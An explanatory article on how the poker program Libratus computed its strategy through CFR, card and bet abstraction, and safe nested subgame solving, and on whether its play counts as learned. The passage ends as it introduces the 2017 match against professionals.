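# Libratus and the case for learned over hand-crafted game strategies

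## What must a poker program do that a chess program need not, and what does "learned" mean?

Libratus is a computer program that beat four leading professionals at two-player poker in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm built it at Carnegie Mellon University and describe how in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018). Popular accounts often cite it alongside AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess, shogi and Go program, as proof that play a machine learns for itself beats rules that people write. Nautilus, for example, attributed the skill of both Libratus and AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. A related claim is that Libratus won because it learned its human opponents' habits, and Big Think's *How about a nice game of chess?* says it learned the game itself by playing against them.

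Whether either claim is right turns on what "learned" and "exploited" mean, and those meanings depend on some facts about poker.

### The game

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is poker for two players ("heads-up") in which a player may bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips ("no-limit"). Both players have to bet something before they see any cards: the dealer pays a "small blind", and the opponent pays a "big blind" of double that amount. Each player then receives two private cards, and a first round of betting follows. Three shared cards go face up on the table, then a fourth, then a fifth, with another round of betting after each deal. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand and the pot), call (match the bet) or raise (match it and add more). If neither player has folded after the fourth round, both show their cards, and whoever can make the better five-card hand from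 their own two cards and the five shared ones wins the pot. In the format that Libratus played, both players start every hand with 200 big blinds, so each hand is a new instance of the same game.

Stakes vary from table to table, so researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/game. Libratus won by 147 mbb/game. For comparison, the *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*, a rival poker program, report that a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game and cite a common rule of thumb that a professional should aim to win at least 50.

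### Why hidden cards change the problem

Chess is a game of perfect information, because both players can see everything relevant on the board. Poker is a game of imperfect information, in which some player knows something relevant that another does not. This distinction is separate from luck and size. Backgammon has dice, but Plaat (2020) notes in *Learning to Play* that people sometimes class it with the perfect-information games because the dice hide nothing. Go is also a perfect-information game, although it has about 10^170 positions, compared with roughly 10^47 positions in chess and about 10^161 decision points in heads-up no-limit hold'em.

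A traditional chess program uses minimax search. It looks some moves ahead, scores each position it reaches, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself, until it has a value for every move available now. This works because the value of a chess position hardly depends on how the pieces got there or on what the players would have done in some other position. A good move also stays good when the opponent knows it is coming.

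Poker has none of these conveniences. When a player makes a large bet on the last round, the value of calling depends on how often that player would have made the same bet with a poor hand, even if the hand is strong this time. Opponents soon learn to fold to a player who bets big only with strong cards and to call one who bets big with everything, so a competent player has to bluff in the right proportion. Brown and Sandholm explain that the value of an action depends on the probability of playing it, and that the best strategy in one situation may depend on strategy in situations that never came up. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) describe the reasoning as recursive. What an opponent's bet reveals depends on what the opponent believes about the player's cards, and that belief comes from the player's own earlier bets.

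### A game with one bet

Mathematicians have studied simplified poker since Émile Borel's 1938 book and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding text of game theory, published in 1944, according to *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models* by Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy. One of the smallest models has a single bet. *The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, solves it for any size of pot and bet. The example below uses the simplest numbers.

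The pot holds 1 unit. One player, the bettor, has either the best possible hand or a worthless one, with equal chance, and knows which. The other player, the caller, knows only the odds. The bettor may check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet exactly 1 unit. If the bettor bets, the caller may fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 1 unit as well, after which the better hand takes all 3 units. With the best hand the bettor should always bet, since a bet never earns less than a check. The remaining questions are how often the bettor should bet with a worthless hand and how often the caller should call.

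For the caller, folding earns nothing from this point on. Calling wins 2 against a bluff (the pot and the bet) and loses 1 against the best hand. If a share *q* of all bets are bluffs, a call earns 2*q* − (1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 1, on average, which is zero when *q* is one third. The bettor is dealt strong and worthless hands equally often and bets every strong one, so a third of the bets are bluffs when the bettor bluffs with half of the worthless hands. The caller does best to fold every time if the bettor bluffs less than that, and to call every time if the bettor bluffs more.

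Checking a worthless hand earns the bettor nothing. Bluffing with it wins the pot of 1 if the caller folds and loses the bet of 1 if the caller calls, so if the caller calls half of the bets, worthless hands earn 0 on average whether the bettor checks or bluffs. Betting the best hand earns 1 when the caller folds and 2 when the caller calls, for an average of 1.5. The bettor holds the better cards only half the time but averages 0.75 over both kinds of hand, gaining an extra quarter of the pot by knowing which hand they hold when the caller does not.

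*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the solution for other odds. With a pot of *K*, a bet of 1 and a chance *P* that the bettor has the best hand, the caller should call with probability *K*/(1 + *K*) and the bettor should bluff with probability 1/(1 + *K*) × *P*/(1 − *P*). When the pot and bet are equal, a bettor who is strong a quarter of the time should bluff with one worthless hand in six. In that game, the caller's frequency does not depend on *P* until *P* reaches two thirds. Ferguson and Ferguson show that from that point on, the bettor should bet every hand and the caller should always fold.

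### Equilibrium, exploitability and exploitation

The bettor's average return in the original game, for three ways of treating worthless hands, comes out as follows.

| Bettor's policy with worthless hands | Caller always folds | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Bluff with half | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always bluff | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given, fixed strategy. Against a bettor who never bluffs, the caller's best response is to fold to every bet. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own, so each strategy is a best response to the other. In this game, the bettor bluffs with half of the worthless hands and the caller calls half of the bets. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player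 the value of the game against any opponent. Here that value is 0.75 for the bettor. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) describes this guarantee as "perfect defence".

Exploitability measures how much less a strategy earns against its worst-case opponent than an equilibrium strategy guarantees. A bettor who never bluffs earns only 0.5 from a caller who always folds, so never bluffing has an exploitability of 0.25. Always bluffing has the same exploitability, against a caller who always calls. Smaller errors lose less, so bluffing with 60% of the worthless hands has an exploitability of only 0.05.

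Low exploitability is a property of a strategy, regardless of the opponent. Opponent exploitation is a nearly opposite policy: deliberately departing from equilibrium to profit from a particular opponent's mistakes, which makes the player exploitable in turn. For example, a bettor might bluff with every weak hand against an opponent who always folds. A player who sticks to the equilibrium wins 0.75 against both an opponent who always folds and one who always calls, without distinguishing between them.

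An equilibrium player can still win money from an opponent's mistakes. If the bettor checks the best hand against an equilibrium caller, that hand earns 1 instead of 1.5, and the caller keeps the difference without having studied the bettor. Beating human players therefore does not by itself show that a program exploited them in the technical sense.

Match results are also a poor guide to exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each throw a third of the time will on average tie with one who nearly always throws rock, but anyone who noticed the habit could consistently beat the second player. The *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* report that two poker programs from the 2016 computer competition, Act1 and Slumbot, came within 20 mbb/game of each other head to head, but a test that probes strategies for weaknesses showed Act1 to be some 1,300 mbb/game less exploitable.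 Such tests give only a lower bound on exploitability, because the full game is too large to compute an exact best response.

### Where a strategy comes from

The two frequencies of one half came from solving two short equations, which took no experience of playing cards. Popular writing tends to call strategies found this way, and several other kinds, "learned", and to contrast them all with hand-crafted rules.

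A hand-crafted heuristic is a rule or weight that people wrote, using their knowledge of the game, to judge positions or choose moves. Traditional chess programs score a position by adding up features such as material, mobility and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. A queen might count for 900 points. Programs can do some of this work themselves; as Plaat recounts, Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s adjusted the weights in its own evaluation.

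An algorithm can also compute a strategy directly. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) did this for Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. They ran a million iterations of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm that plays against itself and shifts towards the actions that would have done better. This produced a table with a probability for every legal action in each of the game's 936 distinguishable situations. The strategy's exploitability was practically zero. CFR required neither expert rules for when to bluff nor a neural network.

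The same researchers then trained a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, to imitate the table, and it matched the table on 96% of actions. A table needs an entry for every situation, whereas a network fits its numbers to examples and then produces an answer for any situation, including ones missing from the examples, with some error. "Learned" now usually suggests a network. Whether CFR learns depends partly on how the word is used. It improves through repeated play, which fits a broad sense of the word, but it is also a method for solving a game, much as algebra solved the game with a single bet.

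Self-play means improving a strategy by playing against copies of itself, and it can produce either a table or a network. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, but in games like poker it may cycle between strategies instead. In the one-bet game, for example, suppose the bettor always bluffs. The caller's best response is to call every time. The bettor then does best never to bluff, so the caller does best to fold every time, and the bettor's best response is to always bluff again. Each change helps against the current opponent, but every strategy along the way is badly exploitable. Averaged over a full cycle, however, the bettor bluffs half the time and the caller calls half the time, which is the equilibrium. CFR's guarantee also relies on averaging. As Schmid and colleagues explain,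 the average of the strategies CFR passes through approaches equilibrium.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the first paper on AlphaZero, uses "tabula rasa" ("blank slate") to describe learning that starts from random play with no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. A network that first imitates recorded human games does not meet this definition, even if it later improves by self-play. A CFR computation that starts with all actions equally likely can meet it without a network.

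End-to-end learning concerns how much of a system is trained. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) describes it as a design principle in which every module is adjustable and all the modules are trained together. In a game program, that means one trained system turns the raw input into the final move, with no hand-designed stage between. A network could learn this way entirely from human games, which would make it far from tabula rasa. A program could also begin tabula rasa without being end-to-end, if it passed its network's output to a search procedure that programmers wrote and training never alters.

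A single program can mix all of these, so it makes more sense to ask where each part came from than to call the whole program learned or hand-crafted.

| Part | What it does | What people may supply | What a computation may supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fix the legal moves and the payoffs | The rules, written into the program | Rules inferred from observed play |
| Description of the position | Turns cards or board into the program's input | Chosen features, or a decision about which hands count as alike | Automatic grouping of similar hands, or features that form inside a network |
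| Evaluation | Estimates the value of a position before the game has ended | Features and weights | A network trained on results or on solved positions |
| Search | Looks ahead from the current position | The procedure, and rules for skipping poor moves | Learned guidance on which moves to examine |
| Strategy | Sets the probability of each action | Rules of play, such as when to bluff | An equilibrium table or a trained network |
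| Opponent model | Predicts what a particular opponent will do | A profile, such as "folds too often" | Statistics or a network fitted to that opponent's past actions |

Few programs need every row. A program that holds a complete strategy for a small game can do without search, and one that plays a fixed equilibrium strategy does not need an opponent model.

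## How did Libratus choose its moves?

Before the match, Libratus computed a strategy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. In the first two betting rounds of each hand, it usually played straight from the blueprint. In the last two, it computed a more detailed strategy for the current situation, using the blueprint mainly to estimate what each hand was worth. A third module, the self-improver, added to the blueprint overnight during the match.

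### Shrinking the game

Researchers set the blinds at $50 and $100 and each player's stack at $20,000, and a bet can be any whole number of dollars. A player may therefore have nearly 20,000 possible actions at a single point, which is largely why the game has as many as 10^161 decision points. Limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, has only about 10^13. In 2015, researchers came close to a perfect strategy for limit hold'em by running a variant of CFR on the entire game. That approach fails for the no-limit game because no computer could visit all of its decision points even once.

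Researchers usually get around this by solving an abstraction, a smaller game that treats similar situations as the same. Libratus's abstraction simplified both the bets and the cards. It had about 10^12 decision points, according to *Libratus*, Brown and Sandholm's short description of the program.

The best reply to a bet of $101 hardly differs from the best reply to a bet of $100, so a program can plan for a limited menu of bet sizes and round any other bet to a nearby size on the menu. Most of the sizes on Libratus's menu were simple fractions or multiples of the pot. Brown and Sandholm based them largely on the most common bets of the best programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. For some bets early in a hand, an optimization algorithm chose the sizes, stopping when small changes no longer improved the set. The menu listed more sizes for the opponent than for Libratus, because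 rounding errors come from the opponent's bets.

Hands can share a strategy too. A flush (five cards of one suit) whose highest card is a king plays much like one whose highest card is a queen, so a program can group them and store a single strategy for both. Libratus did no grouping in the first two rounds, so its blueprint was most detailed there. In the third round, an algorithm sorted 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million groups, or about 22 per group. In the fourth, it sorted 2.4 billion hands into 1.25 million groups, or about 1,900 per group.

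The grouping algorithm resembled the one in Tartanian7, which won the 2014 competition. *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing* (Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) describes how Tartanian7 grouped flops, the first three shared cards. There are 22,100 possible flops, but only 1,755 if flops that differ only by a relabeling of suits count as the same. The algorithm treated two flops as more similar the more often an older grouping had put hands from both into the same group. It then sorted the flops into 60 clusters, a number the researchers chose, and grouped the players' hands within each cluster.

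Groupings like these also discard some information from earlier in the hand. Before the flop, Tartanian7 could tell a king and a three from a king and a four. If the flop then brings another king, a jack and a nine, the difference between the three and the four will almost never matter. Dropping such distinctions, which researchers call imperfect recall, lets a program use more of its groups to describe the current state of the hand. Programs that use imperfect recall have consistently beaten programs that do not, but it removes the general guarantee that CFR will approach an equilibrium.

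### Computing the blueprint

Brown and Sandholm solved the abstraction with Monte Carlo CFR, a version of CFR that samples only parts of the game on each pass. For every action at every decision point, the program keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more (or less) that action would have earned than the program's own mix of actions.

In each simulated hand, the algorithm updates the regrets of one player. It draws the cards at random and samples the other player's actions from that player's current strategy. Whenever the player being updated has to act, the algorithm tries every available action and follows each one to the end of the hand. It averages the results, weighting each action by its current probability, and then adds to each action's regret that action's result minus the average. The next time the player reaches the same point, each action with positive regret gets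 a probability proportional to that regret, and the others get zero. If no action has positive regret, all are equally likely, so the first simulated hand is completely random.

As a small example, suppose the caller in the one-bet game has the same payoffs as before. The first simulated bet is a bluff, and the next two come from the best hand.

| Bettor's hand | Chance of calling | Folding earns | Calling earns | Current mix earns | New regret for folding | New regret for calling |
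|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Best | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

At the start, all regrets are zero, so the caller calls half the time and earns 1 on average against the bluff. Calling every time would have earned 1 more, and folding every time 1 less. Only calling now has positive regret, so the caller calls every bet. Against each of the two strong hands that follow, folding would have saved 1, so the regret for folding rises from −1 to 0 and then to 1. Both actions now have the same regret, so the caller goes back to calling half the time.

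The regrets for calling and folding end up equal because one bluff for every two strong hands is the equilibrium proportion, at which both actions earn the same. Different cards would have left the caller with a different strategy, and the current strategy may never settle, so the blueprint uses the average strategy. Each time the algorithm draws an action for the player it is not updating, it adds one to that action's counter. The action's final probability is its count divided by the total. With imperfect recall, this average may not approach an equilibrium, though Brown and Sandholm report that the method still finds good strategies in practice.

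Many actions in poker are clearly bad, and repeatedly following them to the end of the hand wastes time. Brown and Sandholm's main change to the algorithm was to skip these actions most of the time. Once an action's regret *R* falls below a negative threshold *C*, the algorithm explores it only with probability *K*/(*K* + *C* − *R*), where *K* is a positive constant. For illustration, if *C* were −1,000 and *K* were 100, the algorithm would explore an action with a regret of −1,900 one time in ten. An action with negative regret is normally played with probability zero, so skipping it does not change the average that the other actions are measured against. The chance of exploring any line of play never drops below 2%, because an action that looks bad against the opponent's current strategy may look better once that strategy changes.

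Skipping began about halfway through the run and made the computation three times faster, which let the researchers solve a larger abstraction. It also eased a problem with grouping: situations in the same group share one strategy, so their updates conflict when their best strategies differ. If some of those situations arise only after terrible plays, skipping these plays lets the shared strategy better fit the situations that will come up in a real game. Brown and Sandholm had proved that similar methods without the sampling converge to an equilibrium, but there is no such proof for this version.

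The program ran on 196 nodes (separate computers) of Bridges, a supercomputer in Pittsburgh. Computing the blueprints took roughly 3 million core hours, or about 340 years of work for one processor core. Libratus switched between several blueprints depending on which player acted first and how the humans tended to open.

In the first two rounds, Libratus made one last adjustment before acting. CFR leaves small probabilities on actions that do not belong in an equilibrium, however long it runs. Earlier programs deleted any action whose probability fell below some threshold, which could backfire. Suppose a program opens by calling the big blind with 6% of its bad hands and 4% of its good ones. With a 5% threshold, it would make that call only with bad hands, and an opponent who noticed would know its hand was bad whenever it called. Libratus deleted an action only if it would play that action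 less than 4% of the time with every possible hand.

### Why the end of a hand cannot be solved on its own

By the third round, the blueprint's groups were too coarse for play at the highest level, where the difference between a king-high and a queen-high flush can decide who wins. Far less of the hand was also left to play, so Libratus could solve the rest in detail. Brown and Sandholm call this remaining part a subgame. It covers everything that can follow the bets and shared cards so far, for every pair of private cards either player might hold.

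*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a small game called Coin Toss to show why a poker program, unlike a chess program, cannot solve this part of the game separately from the rest. A coin is tossed, and only one player, the holder, sees how it lands. The holder can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 if it is heads and costs $0.50 if it is tails, or play on. If the holder plays on, the other player guesses the side, winning $1 from the holder if the guess is right and paying the holder $1 if it is wrong.

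The guesser's best strategy depends on what the holder could have earned by selling, even though selling lies outside the subgame. The guesser should say heads 25% of the time, although the rest of the game looks symmetrical once the holder has played on. Playing on then earns the holder $0.50 with heads and loses $0.50 with tails, just as selling does, so the holder averages zero. If the guesser said heads half the time, the holder could sell every heads for $0.50 and play on with every tails for an average of zero, making an average of $0.25 a coin. If tails were the side that sold for $0.50, the guesser should say heads 75% of the time, although the guessing part of the game would be the same.

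Whenever an opponent bet, Libratus had to guess which hand the opponent held. What it could infer from the bet depended on how much the opponent could have won with each possible hand by making a different move.

### Unsafe and safe solving

The simplest remedy is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. The blueprint then gives the probability of each private hand, and the program finds the best strategy against that mix of hands. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe subgame solving, because the opponent may not follow the blueprint. Suppose a crude blueprint for Coin Toss has the holder play on three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. Then 60% of the coins that reach the guesser are heads, so the guesser does best by always guessing heads. A holder who realized this would sell whenever the coin landed heads and play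 on whenever it landed tails, for an average of $0.75.

Safe subgame solving does not assume that the opponent played a particular way earlier in the hand. The program builds what Brown and Sandholm call an augmented subgame, which starts by dealing the opponent a random hand. The opponent can then take a fixed payoff and stop, or enter the subgame and play it out. The fixed payoff for each hand is the blueprint's estimate of what that hand is worth in the subgame. A strategy that loses too much against some hand does badly in this game, because the opponent will enter with that hand and take the fixed payoff with the others. Solving the augmented subgame therefore produces a strategy that limits the opponent to about the fixed payoff or less with each hand, however the opponent played earlier.

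In the Coin Toss blueprint, the guesser says heads half the time, says tails a quarter of the time, and forfeits the remaining quarter, which gives the holder $1. Forfeiting is a clear mistake, which Brown and Sandholm included for solving to correct. Against this guesser, a holder who plays on earns an average of $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails, and these become the two fixed payoffs. A guesser who never forfeits can keep the holder from earning more than either payoff by saying heads anywhere from 50% to 75% of the time.

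An earlier method called Maxmargin picks the strategy in that range whose smallest margin is as large as possible. A hand's margin is its fixed payoff minus the most it can earn by entering the subgame. Here, Maxmargin has the guesser say heads 62.5% of the time, which makes both margins $0.25. The holder's best average falls from $0.50 against the blueprint to $0.375, still well above the zero that a perfect guesser would allow.

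Part of the remaining loss comes from guarding against a holder who plays on with heads, which a sensible holder would not do. Under the blueprint, a holder with heads earns $0.50 by selling and nothing by playing on. The solver can therefore let that holder earn up to $0.50 more in the subgame without making playing on better than selling, which leaves it freer to defend against tails. Raising the fixed payoff for heads from $0 to $0.50 leads the guesser to choose heads 50% of the time and cuts the holder's best average to $0.25.

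Libratus likewise allowed for mistakes its poker opponent had already made. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a two and a seven of different suits, generally considered the worst starting hand, which a player should fold immediately. Older solvers would have protected against an opponent who still held these cards late in a hand, which would have weakened their defence against cards that opponents do play. Libratus kept a running total of how much the opponent would have given up by playing each possible pair of cards this way, and added the total for each pair to its fixed payoff. Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* describes this as being able to give back to the opponent what the opponent has already lost through mistakes.

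The allowance can be too large. If a mistake could lead to a hundred different subgames and the solver inflated the allowance in each one to make up for the chance of never reaching it, the opponent could gain from the mistake. In one small poker game, Brown and Sandholm found that multiplying the allowance by about 1,000 gave the best results, but multiplying it by 100,000 did worse than using no allowance. Libratus used the allowance without a multiplier, which keeps the theoretical protection.

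### Estimates and the 2Δ bound

The rest of the loss in Coin Toss comes from the fixed payoffs, which reflect how well the holder does against a poor guesser. Against a perfect guesser, playing on is worth $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails. If the solver used these values as the fixed payoffs, maximizing the smallest margin would produce the optimal strategy of guessing heads exactly 25% of the time. The solver would need only the value of each of the opponent's hands against that strategy, not the strategy itself.

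| How the guesser's strategy is chosen | Says heads | Holder's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Crude blueprint (forfeits 25% of the time) | 50% | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | $0.75 |
| Maxmargin with the blueprint's payoffs | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| The same, with the allowance for mistakes | 50% | $0.25 |
| Maxmargin with the correct values | 25% | $0 |

Estimating what a strategy is worth is much easier than finding it. Brown and Sandholm tested this on a two-round version of hold'em small enough to solve. With perfect play, one seat wins about 37 mbb/game. They also solved an abstraction only 0.02% of the game's size. Against an ideal opponent, the strategy it produced for that seat could lose 21 mbb/game, and the one for the other seat could lose 112. Yet the abstraction estimated the value of the game at 35, close to the true 37. A coarse blueprint can therefore give a solver good fixed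 payoffs even where its own strategy would play poorly.

Earlier safe methods had used upper limits on what each opposing hand could earn. This guaranteed a result no more exploitable than the blueprint, but it made play too cautious. Libratus used estimates of those earnings instead. Brown and Sandholm call the matching version of the method Estimated-Maxmargin, and their Theorem 1 limits how much wrong estimates can increase exploitability. The theorem compares the method's result with the least exploitable strategy possible when play changes only inside the subgames. If every estimate is within Δ of what the opponent's hand would earn against that strategy, Estimated-Maxmargin produces a strategy at most 2Δ more exploitable.

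The bound is 2Δ because a hand can earn up to Δ more than its estimate, and the estimate itself may already be Δ too high. The first limit holds because no estimate is off by more than Δ, so the ideal strategy would leave every margin at −Δ or better. Estimated-Maxmargin makes the smallest margin as large as it can, so it must do at least as well. In Coin Toss, suppose the solver estimated the value of playing on at $0.60 for heads and −$0.60 for tails, each wrong by $0.10. It would guess heads 20% of the time, and the holder could average $0.05, well within the bound of $0.20.

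The theorem gives no number for Libratus because nobody knows Δ for the full game. It also assumes that the solver maximizes the smallest margin. This is certain if the subgame contains no abstraction, but Libratus's subgames limited the bet sizes, even though they treated every hand separately. According to Sandholm's summary and the short system description, subgame solving could never do worse than the blueprint. In the journal article, however, Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that using estimates could in theory make a strategy more exploitable than the blueprint.

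When a hand reached the third round, Libratus solved the subgame once by the unsafe method, then used safe solving each time the opponent bet or raised. It used the unsafe method first to save storage, because safe solving at that point would have required a value for every hand in every third-round situation, making the blueprint about 50 times as large. Brown and Sandholm say that in medium-sized experiments the unsafe method was competitive in play and usually had low exploitability.

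### Solving again after every bet

An opponent can exploit a program that rounds bets by betting amounts far from the sizes it considers. Rounding $101 to $100 makes almost no difference, but if the program considers only $100 and $200, the right reply to a $150 bet may differ from the right reply to either. Adding more sizes soon makes the abstraction, the simplified game the program uses, too large to solve.

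From the third betting round on, Libratus stopped rounding the opponent's bets to sizes on the menu. When an opponent made a bet outside the menu, it built a new augmented subgame starting from that exact bet. For each hand the opponent might hold, the fixed payoff was the most that hand could have earned with a bet on the menu. The solver then looked for a reply that left the opponent no better off for choosing the unusual size. This works even with a short menu, as long as it includes a few sizes close to the best. In practice, Libratus solved a new subgame after every opponent bet, whether it was on the menu or not. Each solution served as the blueprint for the next, which is why Brown and Sandholm call the method nested subgame solving.

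The solver used CFR+, a variant of CFR that does well when the game is small and the answer has to be precise. It ran 1,000 iterations if the pot held $1,600 or less and 1,900 if it held more, since bigger pots matter more and leave fewer actions to consider. Each game used 50 nodes of the supercomputer. Solving could also start before the third round if no further bets or raises were possible. Otherwise Libratus followed the blueprint for the first two rounds, rounding unexpected bets. The rest of the hand was so large at that stage that solving it would have required grouping cards heavily, and the result would probably have been no better than the blueprint.

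Because each subgame was new, Libratus could also vary its own bet sizes. The first time it solved a subgame in a hand, it raised or lowered all of them by a random percentage between 0 and 8, and kept that change for the rest of the hand. A bet that would have been $1,000 could be anywhere from $920 to $1,080, so the human players kept facing sizes they had not prepared for. The adjustment did not depend on the opponent or how they played.

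Depth-limited methods later greatly reduced the computation needed for this kind of solving. *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* identifies nested solving as the key breakthrough behind Libratus and presents a later program that beat two earlier top programs while running on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

### How much solving helped in games small enough to check

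Brown and Sandholm could not compute the exploitability of Libratus, so they tested its methods on smaller versions of hold'em, where they could find the worst-case opponent exactly. Two of the games stopped after the second betting round and one after the third, and players had only two bet sizes. In each game, the researchers first computed a blueprint with grouped hands (55 million third-round hands in 20,000 groups, for instance). When play reached the last round, they solved it once without grouping hands. The figures are exploitability in mbb/game, so lower is better.

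| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Safe solving cut exploitability to less than a quarter of the blueprint's in all three games. Unsafe solving did best in the small two-round game, but in the large one it made the strategy almost ten times more exploitable than the blueprint. Detailed results in Brown and Sandholm's 2017 paper suggest that this failure is hard to predict. When they used only 2,000 groups in the large game, unsafe solving reduced exploitability from 165 to 38. With 30,000 groups, the blueprint was much better, but unsafe solving made it far more exploitable. This is a reason for some caution about the unsafe step at the start of Libratus's third round. That step may well have worked, as unsafe solving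 did in most of the tests, but nobody can check this in the full game.

In the same results, the estimates' contribution depended on the game. In the three-round game, older safe methods that relied on upper limits reduced exploitability only to between 234 and 252. Replacing the limits with estimates brought it to 76, and further refinements accounted for the last few points. In the large two-round game, however, estimates alone gave 30, worse than the 20 to 23 of the older methods. Reaching 9.84 required the allowance for mistakes and a second change that treated each estimate as uncertain instead of exact.

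A separate experiment tested replies to unforeseen bets. In another two-round game, one player could bet half the pot, three quarters of it or all of it, but the other player's program had planned only for half and all. When that program rounded the missing size, using the best rounding method then available, its exploitability was 1,465 mbb/game, nearly twice what a player loses by folding every hand in full hold'em. Nested unsafe solving reduced it to 148 mbb/game, and nested safe solving to 119. All the leading competition programs of the time relied on rounding, so they had a serious weakness that a knowledgeable opponent could exploit. Libratus still rounded in its first two rounds, but it had planned for many more bet sizes there than the program in this test.

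These experiments are better evidence that the methods work than of how much they helped Libratus. The games had two or three rounds and at most three bet sizes, and the gains might have been larger or smaller in the full game. Libratus's results against Baby Tartanian8, an earlier program by the same researchers, also favoured nested solving.

### What people chose and what the computer worked out

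| Part | People's choices | The computer's results |
|---|---|---|
| Bet sizes | Most of the menu, taken from the habits of earlier poker programs; extra sizes for the opponent | The sizes of some early bets |
| Card groups | The grouping method, the rounds to group and the number of groups | Which hands went into which group |
| Blueprint | Monte Carlo CFR, the rule for skipping bad actions, the 4% threshold | The probability of every action and the estimated value of every hand |
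| Subgame solving | When to start, the unsafe first step, the number of iterations, the 8% limit on random scaling | The strategy for each subgame and the reply to each bet |

Brown and Sandholm state that Libratus's techniques use no expert domain knowledge or human data and are not specific to poker. This is a largely accurate description of how Libratus arrived at its strategy. Nobody wrote rules about when to bluff or which hands to raise, and the blueprint used no records of human games. CFR started from random play, though it ran inside a simplified game that people had designed.

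The menu of bets is the clearest exception. It came from poker programs, so it was not strictly human data, but the bets they used most reflected years of experience with the game. A researcher applying the same techniques to negotiation would have no competition archive to consult. In their conclusion, Brown and Sandholm call the techniques "largely domain independent", which is slightly more modest than their opening claim.

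Later the same year, both of them co-wrote a paper that was more critical of the general approach, *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018). They write that parts of abstraction are often manual and specific to one domain, and that it can miss important strategic details. They also consider it circular, because a designer would already have to know the equilibrium to know which situations can safely share a strategy.

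The grouping of hands is a harder case. Brown and colleagues stress that Tartanian7 clustered flops without hand-crafted poker features, unlike one earlier method. But it relied on an older grouping that the researchers already knew to be good for poker. Li and Huang (2026) write in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* that existing grouping methods depend either on features of a particular game, such as a hand's rank or its chance of winning, or on neural networks that need billions of training examples. Their alternative runs a few iterations of CFR on the full game, records how much each hand earns at each decision, and groups hands with similar earnings.

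Li and Huang's tests suggest that the traditional poker-specific features suit ordinary poker well but lose much of their value when the rules change. On the final round of ordinary hold'em, with 20 groups and ten iterations of CFR, their method was only 9% less exploitable than grouping hands by their chance of winning, and with 200 groups it was slightly worse. In a variant with two separate sets of shared cards, where a hand can be strong on one and weak on the other, it was 66% less exploitable with 50 groups. A method that needs poker-specific features is less general than the CFR computation that follows it.

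Libratus used no neural networks. Its blueprint was a table of probabilities and estimated values, and it computed each subgame strategy with a new run of CFR+. It ran without graphics processors, the chips usually used to train neural networks. DeepStack, by contrast, used neural networks to estimate the value of situations partway through a hand.

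## How did the match go, and how strong is the evidence?

Brown and Sandholm had already lost one match of this kind. From April 24 to May 8, 2015, their earlier program Claudico played 80,000 hands at Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh against four professionals, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) reports that the humans won by 732,713 chips, or 92 mbb/game at 100 chips to the big blind. Ganzfried, who built Claudico with Brown and Sandholm, considers this a relatively decisive win for the humans. Carnegie Mellon University called it a "statistical tie" because the margin was significant at the 90% level but not the usual 95%.

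Claudico rounded unfamiliar bets in every round and solved subgames only in the last one, by the unsafe method. The rounding caused some mistakes that lost it a lot of chips. In one hand, Claudico folded an ace and a four of the same suit after putting in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It had rounded the opponent's raise down, so it was following a strategy for a pot in which it had put only about 7,000. At the real pot size, Claudico needed to win only a quarter of the time for a call to be profitable, and it would have won about a third of the time against the opponent's pair of nines. Polk thought these errors were Claudico's biggest weakness.

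### The 2017 match

The rematch with Libratus ran from January 11 to 30, 2017, at the same casino. Kim and Les returned, joined by Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. All four specialized in heads-up no-limit hold'em. In *Upping the Ante*, Spice quotes Phil Galfond, a professional with more than $2.3 million in live tournament winnings, who expected to lose decisively to any of them. The team was not quite the strongest possible, though, because Polk, whom several players had ranked first in the world before the 2015 match, did not take part.

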